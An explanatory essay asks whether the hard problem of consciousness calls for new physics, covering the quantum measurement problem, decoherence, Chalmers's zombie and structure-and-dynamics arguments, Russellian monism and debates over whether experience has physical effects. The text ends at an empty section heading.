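# Does the hard problem of consciousness call for new fundamental physics? Wigner's friend, quantum theory and gravity

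## What are the hard problem and the measurement problem?

The hard problem of consciousness is the problem of why and how experience accompanies physical processes at all. The measurement problem is that quantum theory, the physics of atoms, light and everything built from them, has two rules for how a physical state changes over time but no exact criterion for when each applies. Philosophers and neuroscientists debate the hard problem, while physicists and philosophers of physics debate the measurement problem, and most of them see no need to consult the other group. A minority suspect that the two problems are connected. Some of that minority expect that consciousness will fit into science only after a change to fundamental physics, either to quantum theory or to the theory of gravity.

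### Easy problems and a hard one

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system. For example, there is something it is like to be a person with a toothache, but presumably not to be a rock.

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers separated the hard problem from what he called the easy problems. These include explaining how a brain tells one stimulus from another and reacts to it, brings information together, reports on its own states, directs attention and controls behaviour. They are only relatively easy, and Chalmers guessed that the details would take a century or two, but scientists know what an answer would look like. Each concerns a function, meaning a job that the system does, and finding the mechanism that does the job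 is enough to explain it.

When someone looks at a ripe tomato, light reaches the retina, cells there respond, and the visual system separates the tomato from the green leaves around it. The person says "red" and reaches out a hand. A neuroscientist could in principle trace every step. But the person also has a sensation of vivid red, and the steps do not seem to explain why. It seems that the same processing could have happened without any sensation. Philosophers call this the explanatory gap.

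Chalmers illustrated what is unusual about the hard problem by comparing experience with genes. Once biologists had shown how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, they had explained how DNA is a gene, because being a gene just means doing that. But someone who accepts a full account of how the brain discriminates and reports colours can still sensibly ask why any of it feels like something. Chalmers applied the same test to a theory from Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who had proposed in 1990 that neural oscillations at 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness. Even if they were right, and the oscillations bind the tomato's colour and shape into a single object, one can still ask why binding should come with experience.

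Some people hold that nothing remains to explain once the functions are accounted for. Chalmers counted the philosopher Daniel Dennett among them, and replied that experience is itself what a theory of consciousness has to explain, so a theorist cannot drop it the way biologists dropped the vital spirit. If Dennett's side is right, the hard problem gives no reason to expect new physics.

### One electron and two rules

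A single electron can show how quantum theory works. Electrons have a property called spin, which makes each one behave like a tiny magnet. In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent silver atoms, which have the same spin as an electron, through an uneven magnetic field. They saw two spots on the screen, whereas ordinary magnets pointing in all directions would have produced a continuous line. According to the University of Southampton's lecture notes *Two State Systems*, a measurement of spin along any axis has only two possible results. For the vertical axis, these are up and down, and the corresponding states are written |↑⟩ and |↓⟩.

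An electron can also be in a superposition, a state that combines both alternatives:

a|↑⟩ + b|↓⟩

The numbers a and b are amplitudes. By the Born rule, the probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.8, the result is up with probability 0.36 and down with probability 0.64. If both are 1/√2, or about 0.71, the two results are equally likely.

An electron whose amplitudes for up and down are both 1/√2 has a spin that points in a definite horizontal direction, say to the right. Measuring its spin along the horizontal axis gives "right" every time. In a batch of electrons of which half are up and half are down, the same measurement gives "right" only half the time and "left" the other half. This difference rules out the simplest version of the idea that an electron in the first state is really up or really down and we just don't know which.

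The difference arises because amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative (in general they are complex numbers). The state "left" is (1/√2)|↑⟩ − (1/√2)|↓⟩. The amplitude for getting "left" from an electron in the state "right" is the sum of ½ from the up part and −½ from the down part, which cancel. This is interference, and it is why Scott Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 9* introduces quantum theory as probability theory generalized "to allow minus signs".

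As long as nobody measures the electron, its state follows the Schrödinger equation, which physicists call unitary evolution. This evolution is smooth, reversible and deterministic, so the state at one time fixes the state at every other time. It is also linear, so each part of a superposition changes as it would on its own, and the amplitudes carry over unchanged. Unitary evolution therefore never removes one part of a superposition and leaves the other.

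Measurement follows a different rule. Suppose an experimenter measures the vertical spin of the "right" electron and finds up. The electron's state is then |↑⟩, and an immediate second measurement of vertical spin will give up again with certainty. This random jump to one alternative is called collapse. An experimenter can check its effect with three magnets in a row. The first passes only "up" electrons. The second measures horizontal spin and passes only "right" electrons. The third measures vertical spin again, and half of the electrons that reach it come out down, even though the first magnet removed every "down" electron from the beam.

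### Where the rules collide

A measuring device is made of atoms, so it ought to obey the Schrödinger equation as well. Schmid, Yīng and Leifer (2025), in *Copenhagenish interpretations of quantum mechanics*, work through what happens if it does. The device starts in a state called "ready". If it works properly, an "up" electron makes it register "up" and a "down" electron makes it register "down":

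|↑⟩|ready⟩ → |↑⟩|"up"⟩

|↓⟩|ready⟩ → |↓⟩|"down"⟩

Linearity then settles what happens to the "right" electron, with no further assumptions:

(1/√2)(|↑⟩ + |↓⟩)|ready⟩ → (1/√2)(|↑⟩|"up"⟩ + |↓⟩|"down"⟩)

The electron and the device are now entangled. The pair has a definite joint state, which contains both readings and cannot be split into separate states for the electron and the device. Under the collapse rule, the same event instead leaves the pair in either |↑⟩|"up"⟩ or |↓⟩|"down"⟩, each with probability ½.

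The measurement problem is that quantum theory has two rules of change, which give different final states for the same interaction, and no precise account of which interactions count as measurements. In principle, a sufficiently delicate experiment on the electron and device together could distinguish the two states, because it would show interference between the two readings if the superposition survives but not if it has collapsed. Nobody knows how to do that experiment for a device with trillions of trillions of atoms.

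This is why physicists can work without solving the problem. When in doubt, they include more of the apparatus in the quantum description, until including still more makes no noticeable difference to the predictions. The physicist John Bell (1990), in *Against 'measurement'*, agreed that ordinary quantum mechanics is just fine for all practical purposes, but objected that it is ambiguous in principle. "What exactly qualifies some physical systems to play the role of 'measurer'?" he asked. He wondered whether the world's wave function (the mathematical form of its quantum state) first jumped when a single-celled creature appeared, after thousands of millions of years, or only later, when there was someone with a PhD.

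### What decoherence does

Real devices do not sit in isolation. Air molecules and light bounce off them all the time, and each collision leaves a trace of the pointer's position in whatever bounced off. So the surroundings become part of the entangled state too:

(1/√2)(|↑⟩|"up"⟩|E₁⟩ + |↓⟩|"down"⟩|E₂⟩)

Here E₁ and E₂ are states of the surroundings that differ in an enormous number of particles. This spread of correlations into the environment is called decoherence. An experimenter would have to control all those particles as well to see interference. Measurements on the electron and device alone give the same statistics as a coin toss between two definite results.

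Decoherence is extremely fast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Role of Decoherence in Quantum Mechanics* (2003, revised 2025) gives the example of a speck of dust with a radius of a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, floating in air. Within a microsecond, interference disappears between positions more than about 10⁻¹³ centimetres apart, roughly the size of a proton. But size alone does not determine whether interference disappears. Experimenters have shielded certain superconducting circuits well enough to observe superpositions of different macroscopic currents.

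Most specialists deny the common claim that decoherence solves the measurement problem. The equation above shows why. It still has two terms, because adding the environment makes the superposition bigger without choosing between "up" and "down". Bell said he had always been puzzled by the idea that losing interference turns an "and" into an "or". The mathematics for the device alone does look like that for "up or down, I don't know which", but the state of the whole still contains both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, decoherence explains why we do not observe superpositions of results, but not why we observe results in the first place. The review *Decoherence, the measurement problem, and interpretations of quantum mechanics*, by Schlosshauer, collects similar disclaimers from people who work on the subject. Claus Kiefer and Erich Joos, for instance, called statements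 that decoherence amounts to collapse "certainly unfounded".

I'd-rather-not-choose is not an option for a theory of everything that happens, so something has to be added, changed or reinterpreted.

### The main answers

Bell argued that either the wave function that obeys the Schrödinger equation does not describe everything, or the equation is not right. Some proposals are based on the first option, others on the second, and one on neither.

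In the Copenhagen interpretation, which comes in many versions, a quantum state is a tool for predicting what an observer will find, so the two final states above need not contradict each other. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, collapse never happens and both terms are equally real, so the device reads "up" in one branch of the world and "down" in another. In the pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles always have definite positions and the wave function guides their motion. Spontaneous collapse theories alter the Schrödinger equation so that superpositions collapse by themselves at random. This happens very rarely for a single particle and almost at once for something as large as a pointer. In relational quantum mechanics, a result is a fact only relative to the systems that have interacted with the thing measured. For QBists,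 a result belongs to the person who made the measurement, and the quantum state expresses that person's expectations.

Physicists do not agree on any of these. The journal *Nature* surveyed researchers in 2025 and received more than 1,100 replies. Of those who replied, 36% favoured Copenhagen, 15% many worlds, 7% the pilot wave, 4% spontaneous collapse and 4% the relational view, according to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*. Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite was correct.

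### The observer in both problems

The hard problem is about what it is to be an observer. The measurement problem involves an observer because the word "measurement" suggests somebody looking at a result, and conscious observation is the only kind of measurement that each of us knows from our own experience to have a definite result. Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, describe a long tradition of trying to solve the two problems together. Its best-known member, the physicist Eugene Wigner, concluded in 1961 from a thought experiment about a friend in a laboratory that consciousness causes collapse. Roger Penrose instead proposes that gravity causes collapse and that conscious experience depends on collapse.

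On a deflationary reading, the observer in quantum theory may be no more than a recording device. Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz, whose textbook Bell criticized line by line, defined measurement as an interaction between a classical and a quantum object, which requires no one to be present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory* points out that none of the mainstream approaches gives conscious observers a special physical role. Chalmers suggested in 1995 that quantum theories of consciousness owe their appeal to a "Law of Minimization of Mystery", the idea that since consciousness and quantum mechanics are both mysterious, the two mysteries may have one source. It is still disputed whether the observer's place in both problems is a clue to new physics or a coincidence.

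## Would new physics explain experience?

The claim that consciousness needs new physics can mean several things, only one of which requires matter to behave differently than current theories predict. The table lists four positions, starting with the view that no new physics is needed.

| Position | What it adds to known physics | Would matter behave differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Nothing | No |
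| Psychophysical laws | Basic laws that link physical states to experiences | No |
| Russellian monism | A claim about the inner nature of what physicists already describe | No |
| Changed dynamics | New laws of motion that apply where there is consciousness | Yes |

Physicalists hold that the physical facts fix all the facts about experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) puts this in terms of supervenience: a system's mental state cannot change unless its physical state changes too. Some physicalists go further and say that an experience of red simply is a certain brain state. Slightly more than half of academic philosophers are physicalists and about a third reject the view, according to surveys mentioned in Scientific American's *Is Consciousness Part of the Fabric of the Universe?*

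In 1995 Chalmers proposed psychophysical laws that would supplement physics without interfering with it. In *Quanta and Qualia*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2016) suggests that such a law might be a compact set of rules for inferring that a system in physical state S has the conscious state C(S), which is presumably empty for a rock. The rules would have to ignore nearly everything that goes on in a brain. Roughly 10¹¹ neurons each fire about a hundred times a second, producing 10¹³ signals a second, but a person deciding whether a string of letters is a word may process only about a hundred bits a second. So the law must specify which few physical details show up in experience, and Kent argues that nobody could derive such a rule from the known laws of physics.

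Russellian monists, named after the philosopher Bertrand Russell, do not change the equations of physics. They hold that physicists describe what matter does, and that experience, or some precursor of it, is what matter is in itself.

If instead the dynamics change, particles in a conscious brain will sometimes behave in ways that the present laws do not predict. This is the only one of the four positions that experimenters could confirm just by observing matter closely enough.

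### From structure, only structure

The best-known argument that physics cannot account for experience comes from Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Physical theories describe only structure and dynamics.
2. Nothing follows from facts about structure and dynamics except more facts of the same kind.
3. Facts about experience are not facts of that kind.
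4. So facts about experience do not follow from any physical theory.

"Structure" here covers how things are arranged in space and time and in the abstract spaces physicists use. An electron's mass, for example, is a number that determines how hard the electron is to accelerate. Its spin state is a pair of amplitudes, together with rules for how they change and what results they make likely. A complete list of such properties gives a pattern and the laws by which it changes, as premise 1 claims.

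Premise 2 allows for surprises. Chemistry follows from physics, at least in principle, and biology from chemistry. But when a cell divides, its parts move and rearrange themselves, so deducing cell division from chemistry means deducing more structure and dynamics.

The argument depends most on premise 3, whose main support is the zombie thought experiment. A philosophical zombie is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a conscious person. It winces when it stubs its toe and complains about the pain, but it has no conscious experience. Chalmers argues that this description contains no contradiction, though he doesn't think zombies exist and thinks the laws of nature in our world probably rule them out. By contrast, nobody can coherently imagine a world physically identical to ours but without water, because the same molecules in the same arrangement would include water.

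Frank Jackson's story of Mary makes a similar point about knowledge. Mary is a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. In 1925, the philosopher C. D. Broad described a version in which a "mathematical archangel" knows everything about the atoms in ammonia but cannot deduce its smell.

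One might object that experience has structure too. Orange looks more like red than like green. Chalmers accepts this, but replies that these are similarities between felt qualities. Someone could learn the whole pattern of similarities without knowing what any of the colours looks like.

Chalmers also uses zombies to argue for the stronger claim that physicalism is false. Let P be all the physical truths and Q some truth about experience, such as that a particular person is in pain. He argues that if we can conceive of P without Q, then P without Q is possible, and so the physical facts do not fix everything. In Saul Kripke's image, God still had work to do after creating all the physics. Many philosophers reject the step from conceivable to possible. But that step is unnecessary for arguing that new physics would not *explain* experience, which requires only that nobody could deduce the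 experience from the physics.

### An awkward consequence

The argument does not depend on which physical theory we have. As Chalmers points out, relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and dynamics but did not narrow the gap between physical processes and experience. The same should be true of future theories.

Suppose physicists discover that large superpositions collapse by themselves, that neurons exploit this, and that the collapses coincide exactly with moments of experience. This would be a major discovery, and doctors might use it to find out whether an unresponsive patient is conscious. But, as with Crick and Koch's oscillations, we could still ask why a collapse should feel like anything, and we could still imagine a zombie whose brain contains all the same collapses.

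In his 1995 paper, Chalmers applied this reasoning to Penrose, who had argued that mathematical insight relies on processes no algorithm can capture. Chalmers said that even if Penrose were right, he would have explained a capacity for reasoning, which is one of the easy problems. Quantum randomness might help explain how people make random choices, and quantum nonlocality might help explain how a brain integrates information, but those are easy problems too. Theories in which consciousness collapses the wave function don't explain consciousness either, because they assume it exists and use it to explain the collapse.

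People who disagree with Chalmers about much else accept this point. The physicist Sean Carroll defends physicalism in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, but he notes that anyone who thinks purely physical things cannot account for experience should expect no special help from collapse, since a collapsed wave function is still a wave function. Kent, who does expect new physics, observes that the hard problem already existed when everyone believed in classical physics, and that it may remain after quantum theory and general relativity have been replaced.

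So the hard problem by itself is a poor reason to expect a new theory of quantum mechanics or gravity. The more convincing someone finds the structure-and-dynamics argument, the less they should expect from such a theory. If the argument works, it points towards psychophysical laws or Russellian monism, neither of which changes the equations of physics. An argument for changed dynamics needs the further premise that experience affects what bodies do. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, finds a version of that premise persuasive and gives a credence of 0.2 to new evolution laws connected with consciousness.

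### Could a future physics be different in kind?

The obvious reply is to deny premise 1 and say that physics may not always be about structure and dynamics. The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested in 1974 that we are like the early Greek philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy. He later wrote that we need "entirely new intellectual tools". Colin McGinn thinks that a solution exists but that human minds may be unable to grasp it, in which case no future physicist will find it.

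Chalmers replies that it is hard to see what such a physics would contain. Physicists introduce a new property because it helps to explain something they have observed, such as a particle's track or the bending of starlight. These observations concern structure and dynamics, and more structure and dynamics has always been enough to explain them. He allows one exception, which is that physicists might end up including consciousness itself in their theories. But consciousness would then be a basic part of the theory, and nobody would have explained it in terms of anything else.

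A version of Hempel's dilemma also arises over what would make such a theory *physical*. If "physical" means whatever is in today's physics, then physicalism is probably false, since today's physics is incomplete. If it means whatever is in the final physics, then nobody knows what physicalism amounts to, and the final physics might include minds. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) avoids the dilemma by restating physicalism as a claim about the empirical content of theories. But the dispute over zombies is about what the world is ultimately made of, which the restated claim no longer addresses.

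In *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, the philosopher Daniel Stoljar distinguishes three readings of "structure" and concludes that the argument fails on each.

On the simplest reading, structural facts are facts about relations. But facts about the distances between points imply the shape of the region those points make up, and that shape is not a relation between the region and anything else. Some facts about experience are also relational, such as the fact that one pain is worse than another.

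Derk Pereboom proposed a subtler reading, in which structural facts include facts about any property that follows from relations among a thing's parts. My brain's shape, for example, belongs to the brain itself, but it may follow entirely from how the brain's parts relate to one another. This reading excludes only "absolutely intrinsic" properties, which do not follow from such relations. The argument then works only if experiences are absolutely intrinsic. Stoljar's example is feeling as if one is touching velvet. Introspection reveals the feeling, but Stoljar doubts that it can reveal whether the feeling depends on relations among smaller things.

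On the last reading, which is Chalmers's own, a structural fact is one that can be stated using only the vocabulary of space and time, laws, mathematics and logic. Stoljar argues that this clashes with another of Chalmers's views, that spatial words refer to whatever normally causes our spatial experiences. If they do, physicists are already talking about experience whenever they talk about space, and the gap between physical and experiential truths closes for a rather trivial reason. Luke Roelofs, in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, replies that a small change to the premise about consciousness restores the argument.

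Stoljar's own diagnosis is that we are ignorant of some relevant sort of physical fact. People who imagine a zombie assume they know, at least in outline, what sorts of physical facts there are. If their picture leaves out a relevant sort, they have only imagined a being that shares the physical facts they know about, which shows nothing about physicalism. Reviewing Stoljar's book *Ignorance and Imagination* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher David Papineau credits him with the best possible case for this view but doubts that it is the right remedy for our puzzlement. Stoljar's later chapter, *The epistemic approach to the problem of consciousness*, addresses the objection that we may be ignorant of many things without being ignorant of anything that bears on the hard problem.

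The ignorance reply weakens the case against physicalism, because it is hard to be sure that every possible physical fact resembles the ones we know. It gives much less support to the hope that a particular new theory will solve the hard problem. Not knowing a fact is no evidence that quantum gravity would supply it. If a new theory of gravity, like every theory before it, consisted of equations for how states change over time, it would not be the kind of physics that Stoljar and Nagel have in mind.

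### Experience as the inside of matter

Russellian monists accept that physicists describe only structure and dynamics, but they draw a different conclusion from it. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch explains the view in *Is Matter Conscious?* (Nautilus, 2017). Charge is a disposition to repel some particles and attract others, and mass is a way of responding to forces and attracting other masses. Even the solid particles of Newton's day were solid only in that they kept other particles out. These descriptions all concern what things do to each other. Mørch argues that there must be something that does these things, or a physical world would be no different from a piece of mathematics.

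On this view, experience is the only thing whose inner nature we know directly. So perhaps the inner nature of matter is experience, and physics describes matter from the outside. One version, panpsychism, holds that even fundamental particles have some very simple form of experience. A more cautious version, panprotopsychism, holds that they have properties that are not themselves experiences but form experience when combined in the right way.

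The view is attractive because it gives experience a causal role while keeping the physical world causally closed. On this view, experience does the pushing and pulling that physicists describe, and zombies are beings with our structure but without our inner nature. The view also requires no change to the laws of physics, although Kent counts the arguments for panpsychism among the reasons to expect new dynamics.

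Its most serious difficulty by far, as Chalmers says, is the combination problem. If each of the enormous number of particles in a brain has some experience, it is not clear why those experiences should combine into one person's experience of seeing a tomato. Gambini and Pullin, in *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025), look to quantum mechanics for a solution. Entanglement is at least suggestive, since it ties many particles into one joint state. But that state is still physical, and a theorist would have to add a principle that makes it a single subject. The proposal also relies on existing quantum theory rather than new physics.

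Critics also complain that panpsychism doesn't help explain anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Scientific American that physicalism offers more "empirical grip", and he has objected that panpsychists cannot explain why people lose consciousness in dreamless sleep or under anaesthetic. A Russellian monist could answer that neuroscientists should explain that in the usual way. But a monist who says this concedes that the view predicts nothing that physicalism doesn't.

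### Electric charge or vital spirit?

Both sides appeal to history. In the nineteenth century, physicists tried and failed to explain electricity and magnetism in terms of mechanics. James Clerk Maxwell and others then treated charge and electromagnetic forces as new basic ingredients of the world. Chalmers argues from this precedent that if experience does not follow from mass, charge and space-time, scientists should add it to the basic ingredients and look for the laws that connect it with the rest.

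Physicalists prefer the example of vitalism. Vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could explain growth, reproduction and adaptation, so they proposed a vital spirit. Biochemists later found the mechanisms, and the vital spirit was no longer needed to explain them. Dennett suggested that a vitalist might still have insisted on a "hard problem" of life, and would have been wrong.

Chalmers thinks the comparison with vitalism fails because vitalists wanted an explanation of what living things do, and biochemists supplied one. Broad, a vitalist who also worried about consciousness, thought that being alive just means behaving in certain ways, but he didn't think the same of having an experience.

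That is a good reply to vitalism as a precedent, but electromagnetism is an awkward precedent for Chalmers too. Physicists accepted charge because it moves things. A balloon rubbed on a jumper attracts hair, for example, and the mechanical theories could not account for effects like that. Carroll makes this argument against panpsychists, who like to compare consciousness with charge. Opposite charges move in opposite directions in an electric field, but a mental property that leaves physics unchanged moves nothing. He adds that a particle's charge never changes, whereas conscious states are supposed to come and go.

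Consciousness would resemble electromagnetism if brains did something that known forces could not explain and simple laws connected that anomaly with experience. Kent acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a dramatic anomaly in living creatures and that any new effect would have to be very subtle. Consciousness would resemble life if scientists explained everything people do and say, including their insistence that experience is left over, and the sense of something left over then faded. Neither has happened. Psychophysical laws that left physical dynamics unchanged would fit neither precedent, because they would be basic laws but unnecessary for predicting how anything moves.

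### Answers that add nothing

Illusionists expect the second outcome. They argue that the brain represents its own workings as having a special inner quality, and that once we understand why it does so, nothing about experience will be left to explain. Chalmers calls such arguments perhaps the most interesting on the physicalist side. He grants that explaining a person's reports of experience might remove everyone else's reason to believe in that experience. But he thinks each of us has a further reason to believe in our own experience, such as a toothache, because we are having it.

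Other physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. For them, pain is a brain state just as water is H₂O. People can know a lot about water without knowing any chemistry, but water and H₂O are still the same stuff. Chalmers objects that someone who knew all the microphysical facts could work out that water is H₂O, but not that a certain brain state is pain. The identity would then be a brute fact, and he says that elsewhere in science brute connections count as basic laws. A physicalist can answer that an identity doesn't need explaining, because there is no reason why a thing is itself. If that is right, the explanatory gap may last forever without being evidence about what the world contains.

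Carroll's version relies on weak emergence. A gas has a temperature and a pressure although no single molecule has either. This description is compatible with the molecular one because many arrangements of molecules correspond to the same temperature. He suggests that certain processes in the brain similarly correspond to "a person experiencing the redness of red". Nobody knows the details of that correspondence, but he thinks it perverse to start by revising physics when physicists understand the matter that brains are made of so well.

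Carroll also reverses the zombie argument. He argues that if we can conceive that purely physical processes amount to consciousness, and whatever is conceivable is possible, then zombies are impossible, because a physical duplicate of a conscious person would also be conscious.

Doubts about zombies also come from the other side. In Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought*, the philosopher Philip Goff, a panpsychist, points out that anyone who can imagine zombies should also be able to imagine people who feel pleasure when stabbed, and whose pleasure makes them scream and run away. Such people seem nonsensical. One could conclude that feeling and behaviour can't be separated in the way the zombie story requires. Goff instead concludes that the mystery is deeper, and that we also need to explain why our feelings fit our behaviour so well.

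Carroll doesn't expect either zombie argument to persuade people who already accept the other. Chalmers thinks that his dispute with those who see nothing left to explain usually comes down to the intuition that there is something besides the functions. He considers that intuition close to an observation, while illusionists consider it one more thing the brain does, which can be explained like the rest.

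## Does talk about experience show that physics is incomplete?

When someone says "my tooth hurts", their tongue and lips move, and physicists claim to know the laws for moving matter. This gives people who expect changed dynamics the further premise they need. Their argument runs:

1. People speak and write about their experiences.
2. The experiences are part of the cause of what they say and write.
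3. Experience is neither part of present physics nor fixed by it.
4. So present physics leaves out a cause of some bodily movements, and will sometimes mispredict them.

Nobody disputes the first premise. Epiphenomenalists, who hold that experiences have physical causes but no physical effects, reject the second. Physicalists reject the third. Russellian monists can resist the conclusion because they think physicists already describe the causal role of experience, but in other terms.

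### Why are we baffled?

The physicist Avshalom Elitzur, in *Consciousness Makes a Difference*, bases his version of the argument on what people say when consciousness puzzles them. In his example, Alice kisses Bob because she loves him. A neuroscientist could attribute the kiss to a process in Alice's brain and ignore what love feels like. But suppose Alice then says, at conferences on the mind-body problem, that her feelings don't seem to be the same thing as the processes in her brain. Elitzur argues that the feeling itself must help cause what she says, since it is what she is talking about, and that people are baffled by qualia (individual felt qualities, such as the redness of red) because they have them.

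The alternative is that Alice is mistaken. Anyone who thinks that experiences are brain processes must say that people like her misperceive their own perceptions. Errors have causes, so neuroscientists should one day find the mechanism behind this one. Elitzur predicts that they won't, and he thinks this turns an old philosophical dispute into a scientific one.

Elitzur calls himself a reluctant dualist because he dislikes one consequence of dualism. If something non-physical moves matter, energy and momentum are not conserved. The neurophysiologist John Eccles hoped to avoid this by having the mind act through quantum randomness at the synapses. Elitzur replies that a random influence would not work, because the look of red has to affect the choice of a rose in the same way every time. A systematic influence would impose order on a random process, and by the second law of thermodynamics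 that takes energy. His only defence is that physics has paradoxes of its own and is due a revolution anyway. In Michael Shermer's podcast episode *Does Consciousness Break the Laws of Physics?* (2026), he argued again that accounting for consciousness may require changing the laws.

### The physicalist's version

The causal closure argument for physicalism also starts from the fact that experiences cause things, but reaches the opposite conclusion. A toothache makes someone reach for an aspirin. By causal closure, the hand's movement has a sufficient physical cause, so far as it has a cause at all. It would be very odd if every such movement had two separate sufficient causes, as a death does when two assassins happen to shoot the victim at the same instant. So the toothache must be the physical cause, or part of it.

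Elitzur and the physicalist therefore agree that experience has effects. They disagree about whether to give up closure or the claim that experience is something over and above the physical. Carroll treats closure as a result of modern physics, at least for the conditions in which people live, because physicists have thoroughly tested the laws for the particles in a brain. Quantum randomness does not leave a gap in closure either, because the Born rule fixes the probabilities. A mind that shifted them would be changing physics, just as it would if it exerted a new force.

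Physicalism allows experience to affect what people do. Carroll points out that if we hear that a woman "was conscious of being watched", we can predict something about what she will do next. On his view, conscious states belong to a higher-level description, as a gas's temperature does, but they are real and have effects. In this sense, her experience can cause her to say "someone is watching me" while every electron follows the known laws. Premise 2 is hard to deny on this reading, but it leads to new physics only for someone who already accepts premise 3.

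### Experience without effects

Epiphenomenalists accept closure and the claim that experience is not physical. They conclude that a brain process causes both the toothache and the "ouch", and that the toothache causes nothing physical, including the "ouch".

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), which Elitzur quotes at length, Chalmers develops a similar thought. His zombie twin also writes about qualia. The twin's writing must have a physical explanation, and that explanation must also work for Chalmers's own writing. Chalmers does not commit himself to epiphenomenalism, and takes Russellian monism seriously as a way to avoid it. Elitzur finds it incredible that a philosopher could write a book about qualia and then say that he would have written the same book without them.

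But this is an expression of disbelief, and Chalmers had already admitted that the position was awkward. A writer at the blog Conscious Entities (2009), replying to Elitzur, agreed that the position was uncomfortable but thought its logic irrefutable for anyone who accepts both qualia and zombies. The writer reasoned that zombies by definition obey our physical laws, and physical processes move the hands and mouths that discuss qualia, so zombies would discuss qualia as we do.

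Kent has a better objection, which he traces to William James in 1879. Natural selection acts on bodies. If experience has no effect on bodies, a person running away from a tiger might just as well be conscious of nothing, or only of the number of particles in their kneecaps. Yet our experience is full of information that matters for survival. It also seems to guide us toward what is good for us. Eating, drinking, friendship and sex mostly feel good, while thirst, injury and rejection feel bad. If feelings did nothing, a creature that found eating agonizing but ate anyway would leave just as many descendants, so evolution could not have matched good feelings to what helps us and bad feelings to what harms us.

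An epiphenomenalist can answer that the psychophysical laws happen to pair the right feelings with the right brain states. Kent finds this "entirely implausible". He says that almost none of the simple laws one could imagine would give creatures a sense that they control their behaviour for their own benefit when physics has already determined it.

This seems to me a real problem for epiphenomenalism, because the theory makes a definite pattern a coincidence. It is not a problem for physicalism. If pain is the state that makes an animal pull its paw out of the fire, or is that state under another description, then pain that attracted animals to fires was never possible, and evolution did not have to eliminate it. Kent rejects this explanation because he already accepts the zombie and knowledge arguments. James's argument is a reason to think that experience has effects, but not that it is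 non-physical.

### Evidence nobody can use

Carroll also objects to passive mentalism, his name for the view that mental properties exist but have no physical effects. People believe in such properties because they look inward and find experiences. But a zombie would also report finding experiences. If zombies are possible, introspection leads to the same report whether or not there is any experience, so it is unreliable. Yet introspection was the whole reason for wanting non-physical properties. Carroll compares a person, as the passive mentalist sees them, to a zombie carrying a sealed box labelled "mental stuff". If the physical person could look inside the box, what they learned would affect their behaviour, which is impossible under passive mentalism.

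Robin Hanson makes a similar argument at Overcoming Bias, using probability. Call the complete state of a brain B. If feelings make no difference to physics, B is exactly as likely if the brain's owner feels something as if the owner is a zombie:

P(B | feels) = P(B | zombie)

By Bayes's theorem, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. So no brain state, past or future, can be evidence about who really feels. Hanson concludes that our confidence about who feels rests entirely on our prior assumptions, not that zombies are impossible. He prefers the simplest rule, that any brain that works out what it would feel if it could feel does feel it. He calls this something like panpsychism, although, as one of his readers objected, electrons have no brains and do not work anything out.

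Chalmers gives the same answer he gives illusionists, that having a toothache is itself a reason to believe that it exists. In Hanson's terms, the evidence includes the experience E as well as B, and P(E | zombie) is zero.

That may be enough to protect what each of us knows about our own experience, but on the passive view experience still doesn't cause what we say. My toothache justifies my belief that my tooth hurts, but it isn't what makes me say so. Chalmers's zombie twin would write the same book as Chalmers, so a reader can't tell from the book whether Chalmers is conscious.

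### Would new laws do better?

An interactionist, who thinks that experience acts on matter, seems to escape all this. Kent sketches how it might work, in what he calls a cartoon and not a serious theory. Let D be one possible distribution of qualia over the whole history of the universe, and let P_q(D) be the probability that quantum theory gives it. Kent supposes that the true probability is

P_true(D) = C × P_q(D) × A(D)

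where A(D) is a weight that depends on the qualia, and C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there were only two possible histories, equally likely according to quantum theory, and the one with more experience had a weight of 1.01 while the other had a weight of 1. Their probabilities would become about 50.25% and 49.75%. Over the history of life, even a slight bias of this kind could favour creatures with richer experience. For that to happen, the physical features that go with experience would also have to be features that brains find useful for processing information, which Kent admits is a very big assumption.

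Even then, pleasure and pain remain a puzzle. One could choose weights that favour pleasant qualia over painful ones, but the equation would work just as well if the qualia it favoured were agonizing. Kent says he has no solution.

Chalmers replied to Elitzur along these lines in 1996, writing that interactionism was "of little help" because experience would still be irrelevant to explaining what we say. Suppose a physical state P fixes an experience M, and M fixes a piece of behaviour B. As Carroll notes in another context, a physicist could leave out M and write a law that goes straight from P to B. A creature that obeyed the new law but felt nothing would talk about qualia exactly as we do. If experiences could vary independently of physical states, the physicist could not leave out M in this way. But experiences would then need equations of their own, and one could imagine something that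 obeyed those equations without feeling anything.

I think this is the strongest objection to the argument from talk. The argument's supporters want new physics because a zombie could write books about consciousness under current physics, but a zombie could also do so under the new physics.

### Explaining the reports

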